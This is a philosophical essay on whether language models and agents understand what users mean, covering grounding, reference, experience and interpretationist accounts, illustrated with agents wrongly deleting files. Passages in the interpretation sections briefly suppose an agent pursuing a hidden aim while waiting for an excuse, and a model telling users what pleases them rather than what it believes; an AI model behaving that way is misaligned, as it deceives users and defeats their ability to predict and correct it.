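If internal structure can be a sign of understanding, some internal states should be signs of misunderstanding. Millière and Buckner describe a test for an error that comes from a wrong internal state. Applied to an agent that has deleted the closed project, it would run like this:

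1. Probe the activations from just before the agent chose a file. They should show "more than a year old", although the user meant superseded.
2. Restore the folder and run the agent again with the same instruction, but shift its activations to "superseded".
3. See whether it now deletes Monday's copy.

If it does, the misreading probably caused the wrong deletion. If the probe had shown "superseded" all along, the mistake must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a mistyped path. These cases often can't be told apart from the agent's log alone.

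The researcher would also need a control, because the shift might change which file the agent picks without changing how it reads the instruction. Forcing the bridge feature to ten times its maximum changed how Claude described its own body, but not by correcting a misreading. One control is to apply the same shift in a folder where both readings pick out the same file. If the shift changes only how the agent reads the instruction, its choice should stay the same.

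The Othello experiments come close to this test, but they start by changing the internal state rather than with a mistake. Researchers made a network's correct internal board wrong, and the network then chose moves that suited the wrong board. A false internal state drove its actions, but the researchers had put it there. The experiment that erased singular and plural also turned good performance into bad. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with a hypothetical mistake that the model makes by itself, choosing a plural verb for a singular subject because its internal state is set to plural.

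The championship Othello network would be a natural place to look for a real case, since its top choice was illegal about 5% of the time. A researcher could check whether its internal representation of the board was wrong when it chose an illegal move, then correct the wrong square and see whether the illegal move disappeared. Even a clear success would only show an error about a board. Misunderstanding an instruction is an error about what somebody meant, which is much harder to label, and a probe can only distinguish among readings its designer thought of. If the agent had taken "old" to mean files with "old" in their names, a probe trained on the other two readings would still have output one of them.

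## Whether understanding needs contact with the world or experience

A probe might find a pattern of activity showing that a chatbot had taken a supporter to mean Manchester United rather than Sheffield United. But a researcher gave that pattern its label. Some critics say that the pattern is not about a football club, because a model that has only received text has had no contact with football clubs. Others say that a machine lacks the experiences that understanding requires. If either objection is right, a machine could pass every behavioural test, have a well-ordered internal structure and still understand nothing.

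### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how symbols inside a machine could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish this from the problem Searle raised with the Chinese Room, which was whether a machine understands, not only whether its symbols are about anything. Harnad was more hopeful than Searle, and proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, so that a system with the word "horse" could also recognise horses.

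Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually takes one speaker's place. In van Duijn and colleagues' retelling, the octopus manages small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help against a bear, because it has never encountered anything the words refer to.

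The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. A model trained only on text receives only form, meaning strings of marks.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside the text. For Bender and Koller, this is what speakers intend to communicate.
3. Nobody can learn such a relation from the forms alone.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn what its words mean.

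The octopus's failure is the weakest part of the case. Bender and Koller also predicted that it could not explain how to build a catapult for coconuts, but Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answered such questions plausibly. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a model's training text probably includes a lot of advice about bears. The numbered argument doesn't depend on the failure, however, because even if the octopus gave excellent advice, Bender and Koller could say that only the islander knew what it meant. Researchers were divided on the conclusion. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of those working on language technology agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

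### Reference through a community

The conclusion is about what a model can learn, so to show that the model's words are meaningless, a critic must also assume that words refer to things only if their user knows what those things are. Mandelkern and Linzen reject this assumption in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

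Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it mistakenly credited him with something Gödel did. If Luke's beliefs determined whom he was talking about, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel. It refers to Peano because Luke learned the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. This is the externalist view of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. Like Burge's patient, who is mistaken about what arthritis is, Luke relies on other people's use of a word to connect him with something he knows little about.

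A model trained on the sentence that Luke read might join the same chain. People used the words in its training text to refer to things, and the words have that history whether or not the model has access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen compare the model to Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and has learned to converse through a text screen. They expect most people to agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. But people may agree partly because Izzy is human and they assume that he is conscious and wants to communicate.

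Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community whose words it uses. One reason for doubt is that Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name as the person they learned it from did, and a model may have no such intention. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build models to continue past patterns of use. Pepp argues that no intention is needed, because people can pass on a name by repeating it mechanically.

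A model can also name things that nobody has named before, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with text characters. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this the novel reference problem, since a new name has no history for the model to inherit. Coding agents face this problem whenever they create and name a folder.

Inherited reference seems plausible for ordinary words, but it is so easy to achieve that it is weak evidence of understanding. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even n-gram models, which choose each word by counting short sequences in their training text, produce meaningful text. A photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano, though no one would say the photocopier understands logic. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything by using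 them. A chatbot's sentence "Manchester United won 2–0" could be about Manchester United even if the chatbot had nothing in mind.

### Meaning from relations among words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the second premise. They point out that "justice" refers to no obvious object in the world and that "perpetual motion machine" cannot refer to one, yet both are meaningful. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to objects than it seems, since people would still recognise stamps as stamps if a country made them of clear glass, or larger than a house for very large parcels. Something counts as a stamp, roughly, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery,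 and text is full of evidence about those relations.

Some experiments suggest that models learn how words relate to each other. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid drawn with text characters. GPT-3 could then apply other direction words correctly, even after the researchers rotated the whole grid. It could not do so when they scrambled the directions so that the words no longer stood in their usual relations to each other.

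The same result shows that relations alone do not connect concepts to the world. Turning a compass by 90 degrees preserves every relation among its directions, since north is still opposite south and a quarter turn from east. Someone who knew only these relations could not say which way north is. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something else must tie one of them to the actual world. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block's version of the theory also included links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks in any straightforward sense.

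Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but they treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role. People who had never heard of hydrogen also lacked part of today's concept of water, yet their word "water" still meant something. For "United", relations to other concepts may be enough. Sheffield United and Manchester United have different grounds, rivals and histories, so a model that knew all of these could tell the clubs apart without having seen a match.

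### Training that depends on how the world is

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations among words are not enough to connect a model's internal states to the world, but argue that those states can be connected to it in another way. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: a representation's connection to its object in the world, to the senses, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed on, and to a store of facts. Only the first, referential grounding, solves the problem by itself, because the others connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them is connected to the world.

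The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. The system's states must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. The second condition draws on Dretske's and Millikan's idea that a state can be wrong only if it has a function it can fail to perform.

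For the first condition, the authors point out that text carries information about the world because people write it in response to the world. The connection is indirect, but most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it because others have told them about it. For the second condition, they appeal mainly to posttraining. When human raters prefer accurate answers, success in training depends on the facts. If raters reward a chatbot for saying that Sheffield United play at Bramall Lane, training will tend to preserve the internal states that track which club is which. Such a state misrepresents when it responds to the wrong club.

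This is the most useful of the three replies for explaining misunderstanding, because it explains how the model can be wrong. But raters reward what they like as well as what is true, so the training history may not settle which function a state has, as with Dretske's bacteria. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

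Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding makes error possible, whatever else understanding requires. For example, a state about Manchester United can be the wrong one for a model to be in when someone is talking about Sheffield.

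### What cameras, tools and bodies change

The octopus argument applies to models trained only on text, but many current models also take images. Images might help connect a model's outputs to the world, as with an image classifier that labels a photograph "class 949". Chen and colleagues explain that, on the view that a label's meaning depends on its history, this label is about strawberries because the training photographs were of strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries.

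Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network's states to be about the world. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network is trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. It would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but it would still be predicting recordings of other people's contact with the world, much as a language model predicts their sentences. Although it would have far more information about the world than a language model has, whether its states were about the world would still depend on what training had selected them to do.

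Likewise, a language model that passes commands to a separate controller gains nothing merely because the controller moves a robot arm. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on images, language and movements together. Training keeps some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot bring about the right result, so in this case the body does affect what the states have been selected for.

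Software agents are an intermediate case. An agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it has received feedback on its use of the words "file" and "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues accept that this weakens the octopus argument, but note that the feedback usually arrives as text and changes the model's weights only if developers later train on it. As of October 2026, they knew of no test of whether acting in this way changes a model's representations. Still, the history requirement looks easier to meet for "delete the old backups" than for "United", because the agent can open, compare and destroy the backups, whereas a chatbot usually knows a football club only from what people have written.

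Chen and colleagues point out that training on machine-generated text may improve a model's performance while weakening its connection to the world. When developers train successive models on such text, the models can eventually fail altogether.

### Two patients with one therapist

Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has treated Alex but would be in the same internal state if it had instead treated Alex B., her near-double. The case isolates the history requirement by raising the question of which woman the therapist understands.

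If understanding consists of internal structure or abilities, there is no reason to say that the therapist understands Alex rather than the other woman. Its model of its patient fits both women, and it could presumably advise either equally well. Conceptual roles, which might distinguish the two football clubs, do not distinguish the women either. If history matters, the therapist understands only Alex, because only Alex shaped its internal state.

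The case resembles Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, an Earthling and a Twin Earthling may have the same beliefs about "water". Putnam argued that they are still talking about different liquids, because people on each planet have been using the word for their own liquid.

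Putnam's example is about what words refer to, and applying it to understanding takes a further step. A defender of an ability-based account could say that the therapist's thoughts are about Alex, but that it understands a kind of person to which both women belong. This seems reasonable if the thing to be understood is a pattern of anxiety, but less so if it is Alex herself. Most patients would probably not feel understood by a therapist that had never heard of them, however good its advice would have been.

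The therapist cannot misunderstand Alex B. by misreading her words until she says something to it. Suppose she logs in to Alex's account by mistake and types "Ruth rang again". Both women have a difficult sister called Ruth. The only Ruth the therapist has heard about is Alex's sister, so it takes the message to be about her and misreads it.

Whether this counts as a misunderstanding depends on what happens next. If the therapist only suggests waiting a day before ringing back, its advice is the same under both readings, and the difference may not be large enough to matter. If it offers to write to Ruth and takes the address from Alex's file, the letter goes to the wrong woman. (The address has to be in the clinic's records and not in the therapist's internal state, which would otherwise have differed between the two patients.)

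Before the therapist opened the file, its internal state fitted both sisters equally well, so it is hard to say what it got wrong without appealing to its history. History therefore seems important for identifying errors about particular people and things, even if not all understanding requires it. But history may not always settle whom a thought is about. If Alex B. used the account for a year, much of the therapist's history would be with her, and its thoughts about "Alex" might no longer be clearly about either sister.

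### Reasons to require experience

An AI therapist with the right history might still never have felt anything. Searle argued that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become so. One of his reasons was that a person can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same substance. The person would reach for the same glass either way, so behaviour does not distinguish the two desires. Searle thought only a conscious point of view could. If he was right, a machine that could never be conscious would have no states about anything, whatever its training.

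A defender of conceptual roles can explain the difference without appealing to consciousness. In a network, the state for "H₂O" might lead to states for hydrogen and oxygen, while the state for "water" leads to states for thirst and rivers. Searle would presumably answer that these are only more symbols, and the question would again be whether relations among symbols can give them meaning.

Another reason is the feeling of grasping something. Chen and colleagues give the example of learning that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. Someone who then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn may feel that they understand the fact for the first time. Some philosophers think such conscious imagining is essential to understanding. But the picture also gives people the ability to judge at a glance how the Sun and the Earth compare. A calculator can do part of this by taking the cube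 root of 1,300,000, which shows that about 109 Earths would fit side by side across the Sun. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in understanding comes from the experience and how much from what the person can now work out.

The requirement is most convincing for understanding other people. To understand someone who is grieving, a friend plausibly has to imagine the loss from that person's point of view, which may require knowing what grief feels like. The mother who told her daughter that she did not know what love was had a similar thought. People also value expressions of empathy less once they learn a machine produced them, though this may show only that they want someone to care about them.

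Even here, experience might be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person may have to feel love to form an adequate internal model of it, although the understanding then consists in the model. A widow who lost her husband thirty years ago may feel no grief today and still understand a newly bereaved friend better than most people do. If experience is only a cause, the experience requirement becomes a special kind of history requirement, and whether millions of written accounts of grief could produce the same model in a system that had never felt any becomes partly an empirical question.

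### Reasons to doubt it

The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Many people think they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. When a speaker mentions "United", a friend who thinks of Manchester and a friend who thinks of Sheffield may have exactly the same feeling of having understood, even though only one of them is right. The feeling cannot be what makes that friend right, although this doesn't show that a being with no feelings at all could understand.

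People also understand much without being conscious of it. A doctor who is asleep still understands anatomy, and a driver can respond correctly to a road sign while thinking about dinner. These examples count against the view that understanding is a conscious episode. They count less against Searle, since the doctor can wake up and the driver can turn their attention to the sign. A case of understanding in a system that could never be conscious would refute him, but whether such a case exists is what the two sides disagree about.

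Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it. Anyone who holds that all understanding requires experience must therefore leave open whether machines understand, or settle the question by assuming that machines have no experiences.

It seems more reasonable to let the need for contact or experience depend on what is being understood. There is a fair case that understanding grief involves having felt something like it, but the case is much weaker for an instruction about backups or a remark about "United". A person who finds football tedious and has never been to a match can still know which club a supporter means.

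### What becomes of the "United" error

If neither the chatbot nor its words refer to anything, the chatbot cannot have mistaken one football club for another. The supporter still got the wrong answer, so a critic who accepts that they don't refer must explain what went wrong in another way.

| View of the chatbot | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| It has states about the clubs, and understanding needs no experience | It took the supporter to mean the wrong club |
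| It has states about the clubs, but understanding needs experience that it lacks | It represented the wrong club, and whether this is a misunderstanding depends on whether that needs experience too |
| Its words refer to the clubs, but it refers to nothing itself | Its answer was about the wrong club, though it had not confused the clubs |
| Neither it nor its words refer to anything | It produced text that the supporter reads as being about the wrong club |

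The last description is consistent, and an engineer could work with it. The supporter didn't mention Sheffield, so the model continued with text about the more likely club. The critic can say the answer is wrong because it isn't what the supporter wanted, without claiming that the model means anything itself.

The description becomes awkward when the critic tries to explain what would have prevented the error. The supporter could have written "Sheffield", mentioned Bramall Lane, referred to an old season ticket or, if the model accepted images, sent a photograph of the team's shirt. These inputs have little in common as text or pixels, but each indicates which club the supporter means. A critic can reply that people see this connection, while the model only responds to each input as training has shaped it to. That reply would be less persuasive if researchers found that all four inputs worked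 by changing the same internal state, although a critic such as Searle would still say that the state was not about Sheffield United.

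## Attributing understanding by interpretation

The supporter says that the chatbot took "United" to mean Manchester United, while the critic says that it only produced text about the wrong club. They may still agree about everything it did and would do next. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind think the correct description is the one that best explains and predicts the chatbot's behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* roughly defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well.

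On this view, a system understands a request if the best way to explain and predict what it does is to assume that it has grasped what the speaker wanted. Meeting this condition would constitute understanding, not just provide evidence of it.

### Predicting a system from what it ought to do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, a person uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, a person assumes that it will work as designed, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, only the physical stance will help. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, and it has four steps:

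1. Decide to treat the system as rational.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. As a rule, credit it with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants if those beliefs are true.

An interpreter uses a system's circumstances, history and purpose to attribute beliefs and desires to it and predict what it will do. The interpreter can attribute false beliefs, but each needs its own explanation, mostly in terms of true ones. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar and that something looks like a snake to him.

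This seems to count far too many things as believers. A lectern could be described as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that the description doesn't help anyone predict anything new, since whoever invented it already knew that the lectern would stay put.

Another worry is that understanding would depend on who is watching. Dennett's earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) defined an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it, so a machine might have beliefs for a layperson but not for an engineer. Ten years later Dennett rejected that reading, arguing that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Suppose Mrs Gardner answers the phone and tells her husband to pick up some wine, since he is bringing his boss to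 dinner. Anyone who overhears can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian who tracked every particle could predict the same thing, but would miss that a different route or shop would have led to the same result.

Dennett attributes very thin beliefs even to a thermostat. Connected to a water tank instead of a boiler, the same device would regulate the water level, so little ties its states to temperature. If an engineer gives it a camera, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it will suit fewer and fewer other settings. In practice, then, a criterion that looks purely behavioural requires a good deal of internal organisation. Block's lookup machine would be an exception, because its replies would be as predictable from the intentional stance as Aunt Bertha's, but nobody could build it.

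### Working out meanings and beliefs together

Dennett's procedure gives little guidance on what a system's words mean. Donald Davidson made this the central problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that nobody can tell what a speaker's sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or the reverse. Davidson imagined a radical interpreter, who starts with no knowledge of either.

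The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* works through an example that Davidson took from W. V. Quine. At noon on Saturday, with a rabbit in view, a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" and evidently holds it true. The interpreter gathers more cases and finds that speakers hold the sentence true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. From this the interpreter infers a truth condition:

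"Gavagai!" is true, spoken by x at time t, if and only if a rabbit is visible to x at t.

The interpreter then divides sentences into words, uses the words to interpret new sentences, and keeps revising both meanings and beliefs until they fit the speaker's behaviour as a whole.

The inference to the truth condition needs an assumption, because the same evidence would fit a speaker who uses "Gavagai!" to mean that a cat is visible and always mistakes rabbits for cats. Davidson's principle of charity rules out this interpretation. It assumes that the speaker's beliefs fit together logically (coherence) and that in simple cases the speaker believes what the interpreter would believe in the same position (correspondence). Charity still allows the interpreter to disagree with the speaker. If the speaker has been looking into bright sunlight, for example, a false belief about a rabbit may be the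 more reasonable one to attribute.

Other versions of the procedure start from different evidence. David Lewis's version gives the interpreter every physical fact about the person being interpreted, a man called Karl. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares Lewis's version with Davidson's and proposes a third for AI.

| Procedure | What the interpreter starts from | What the interpreter works out |
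|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Circumstances, history and purpose | Beliefs, desires and a prediction |
| Davidson's radical interpretation | Behaviour, including which sentences the speaker holds true, and its surroundings | Meanings and beliefs together |
| Lewis's radical interpretation | All the physical facts about a person | Beliefs, desires and meanings |
| Chalmers's computational interpretation | A network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, with relevant facts about its environment | Beliefs, goals and similar attitudes |

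Lewis's task was never practical, since nobody has complete knowledge of a brain. But researchers can record nearly everything that happens inside an artificial network, so Chalmers proposes building a "thought logger", a system that would list another system's goals and judgements as they change. No reliable method for this exists yet, and he expects the work to take decades.

### One deleted file and three explanations

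A user tells an agent to tidy a project folder. The agent sorts most of the files into subfolders but deletes the only copy of some interview notes that the user wanted. At least three explanations fit the agent's behavior.

| Explanation | What the agent takes "tidy" to mean | What it believes about the notes | What it is trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading | Keep only the finished work | They are the only copy | What the user asked |
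| False belief | Sort the files and remove duplicates | The final report contains them in full | What the user asked |
| Unusual aim | Sort the files and remove duplicates | They are the only copy | Have as few files as possible |

Only the first row describes a misunderstanding of the instruction. But the deletion is not evidence for one row over another, because it would be sensible for the agent under each of them. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson holds that belief, desire and meaning cannot each be analysed in terms of the other two, so an interpreter has to work out all three at once.

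More evidence does not always help, because someone who favors one explanation can keep it by changing another assumption about the agent. Suppose that the agent, when asked, says that tidying never includes deleting the only copy of a file. This is evidence against the wrong reading, but a defender of that explanation can say that the agent is only telling the user what they want to hear. If the log shows that the agent opened the notes first, a defender of the false belief can say that it read only the opening lines, which also appear in the report. If the agent leaves forty useless files alone in another folder, a defender of the unusual aim can say that it thought those files were protected.

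A better approach is to run the agent again on copies of the folder and change one thing each time.

| What changes | Wrong reading predicts | False belief predicts | Unusual aim predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user adds "but keep anything that exists nowhere else" | Keeps the notes | Deletes them | Deletes them |
| A file log in the folder shows that the notes are the only copy | Deletes them | Keeps the notes | Deletes them |
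| The user asks only for a list of the files | Keeps the notes | Keeps the notes | Deletes them |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern across the three runs. The agent should learn from a log that the notes are the only copy. A user who told it this would also be hinting that the notes matter, and the hint could correct a wrong reading. The last run is the least conclusive, because an agent with an unusual aim might wait for an instruction that gave it an excuse.

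Someone could still protect a favourite explanation after all three runs, but only by adding more and more assumptions. If a defender of the false-belief explanation has to add that the agent overlooked the log, and then that it overlooked a second, clearer one, the explanation starts to resemble the story about the lectern, which fits whatever has happened and predicts nothing. A contributor to the forum discussion *grokking the intentional stance* sensibly suggests requiring an interpretation to predict behaviour in new kinds of situation as well as fit past behaviour.

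Charity also affects which explanation an interpreter should try first. By Dennett's rule, a false belief needs a history, such as a report with an appendix called "Interview notes". If the folder contains nothing like that, a misreading of "tidy" is the better first guess, since plenty of people do use the word to mean throwing things out. An unusual aim also needs a special explanation, which is normally a good reason to consider it last when interpreting a person. The case is weaker for a trained network, because an interpreter has less reason to assume that its aims resemble human ones.

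Some choices between interpretations may remain open no matter what anyone observes. One interpreter might say that the agent takes "tidy" to include removing duplicates, while another says that it takes "tidy" to mean only sorting but believes that people who ask for sorting also want duplicates removed. The two interpretations could lead to the same predictions in nearly every case. Davidson compared such alternatives to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The choice matters little here too, because on both interpretations the agent has misunderstood what the user meant if the user wanted to keep the duplicates.

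### Attempts to debunk the attribution

A critic can accept this procedure for people but think it gives wrong results for language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "deflationism" for the view that all attributions of mentality to language models are mistaken, and "inflationism" for the view that some are correct or appropriate. It examines two deflationist strategies.

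The robustness strategy relies on failures as evidence. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect cheating or memorisation. A model that solves a problem but fails on a slight variation raises the same suspicion. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that failures often have other explanations. A model may miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters.

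Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. But people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although it was Noah's ark, and nobody concludes that they can't understand the question. A single failure of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand. This comparison doesn't defend a model that fails most variations of the riddle, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would count strongly against attributing understanding to it.

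The etiological strategy is to argue that talk of understanding is superfluous because the model was trained to predict text or because it multiplies matrices. This works only if the causal explanation competes with the mental one and is better. Often the two don't compete. Neurons and thirst both explain why a person reaches for a glass. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is also doing arithmetic, and overlooking this is the redescription fallacy.

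The causal explanation may also be worse because it is less informative. "It multiplies matrices" is true whether a chatbot answers about Sheffield or Manchester. "It took 'United' to mean Manchester United" lets us predict that the chatbot will send the supporter to Old Trafford if asked for directions to the ground.

This reply works against slogans, but a debunking explanation can be specific. The explanation "It says Manchester whatever comes before" also makes predictions. If they hold up in conversations that mention Bramall Lane, it explains the chatbot's answers better than the claim that the chatbot interpreted anything. Pfungst debunked Clever Hans by finding the cue the horse responded to. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves accept one debunking argument as plausible. A model's training text is full of people describing their feelings, which may fully explain why the model describes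 feelings, so such descriptions are poor evidence that it has any.

Their own position, modest inflationism, takes ordinary talk about models as a starting point that evidence can overturn. It allows attributions of belief, desire and knowledge, which some respectable theories say require only internal states with the right content and causal role. It is much more cautious about consciousness. Understanding an instruction seems to belong with belief and the other less demanding states, provided it doesn't require conscious experience.

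One objection is that this makes the claim trivial, because anything can have "beliefs" if the word is defined loosely enough. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that an internal state with content and effects on behaviour is a real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. That seems right, but the modest view then depends on evidence about what is inside a model, and it gets little support from the fact that many people attribute beliefs to models.

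### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein review that evidence in the version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* published in *Philosophy of AI* in 2026. They conclude that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Having these attitudes also requires stable dispositions to act, since on an interpretationist view a desire is whatever goal a system's actions promote if its beliefs are true.

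Games provide some support for attributing understanding by interpretation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had already played the responder. Coding agents are a stronger case, because they break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the code has a bug and wants to fix it.

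Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of habits rather than a coherent set of aims. The first reason seems the weakest, because an employee also works towards goals somebody else set. The third reason is more serious. If an agent deletes the notes out of a habit of deleting text files, no aim it pursues elsewhere will help anyone predict the deletion.

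*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the names that models invent for new things. Beliefs and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than implementation details do, so Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become somewhat more confident that models have such states. The argument is sound, but it will barely raise the confidence of someone who thinks interpretationism is almost certainly false.

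Wittgenstein's followers are divided for a different reason. He wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* that people say something thinks only if it is a human being or like one. Causal Map's posts stress how naturally people now apply words like "thinks" to chatbots, while others stress how unlike people chatbots are. *Asymmetric Communication* reports that O'Connor thinks behaviour alone cannot settle whether a model takes part in a language game, and that Bottazzi and colleagues regard models' fluency as a kind of bewitchment. Fenoglio holds that a chatbot's answer has meaning only because someone takes it up and assesses it. This view describes well who is responsible for checking the answer, but it does not help a user predict whether the chatbot's next answer will be right.

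### What people attribute in practice

Everyday attributions of understanding to chatbots began with ELIZA, which Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to in private. Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that the program looked for the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, matched the sentence to a template, changed "my" to "your" and put the result into a stock reply. If it found no keyword, it returned to an earlier remark or replied with something like "Please go on".

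Weizenbaum chose the role of a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient charitably assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. ELIZA's users interpreted the program with the same charity and supplied nearly all of the sense themselves. Anyone who relied on the intentional stance to predict ELIZA's answers would soon have found that the program did not understand, because it could not say whether the patient had been on water, as a listener who understood the remark about the boat could.

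Later studies have measured such impressions. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, asked 300 US residents how capable they thought ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it was, and people who used it more often gave higher ratings. The survey was about consciousness, though, and someone can think a chatbot understands English without thinking it feels anything. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites nationally representative research in which people's metaphors for AI became more human-like over time. The paper also cites user studies in which human-like interface features changed how accurate people thought a system was.

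*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment that gives more direct evidence of what influences these judgements. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person.

| System | How often judges chose it as the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a human-like character | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
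| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

The two versions of GPT-4.5 had the same weights, so a few paragraphs of instructions doubled its success rate without teaching it anything about the world. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which could answer far more questions on almost any subject. The judges were trying to identify the human, not to assess understanding, so these results don't show that they thought ELIZA understood more than GPT-4o. They do show that the impression of a mind a system gives in a short conversation can have little to do with what the system can do.

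First impressions thus seem to reflect style, familiarity and interface design at least as much as anything deeper. But when a user relies on an attribution, they also test it. Someone who works with a coding agent for a month, and expects it to know what "the old version" refers to, will find out each time whether it does. An attribution that holds up through many such tests probably does reflect something in the system that keeps its behaviour in line with what the user means, though the tests don't show what that is.

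### Rewordings, characters and wrong explanations

Some models answer the same question differently when it is reworded. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they offer two replies. The first is that each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The second is that one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the answers, and what the model says differs from what it believes. Both replies could become as empty as the story about the lectern. The first helps only if each session is consistent enough to predict, and the second only if someone can predict which wording will please the user.

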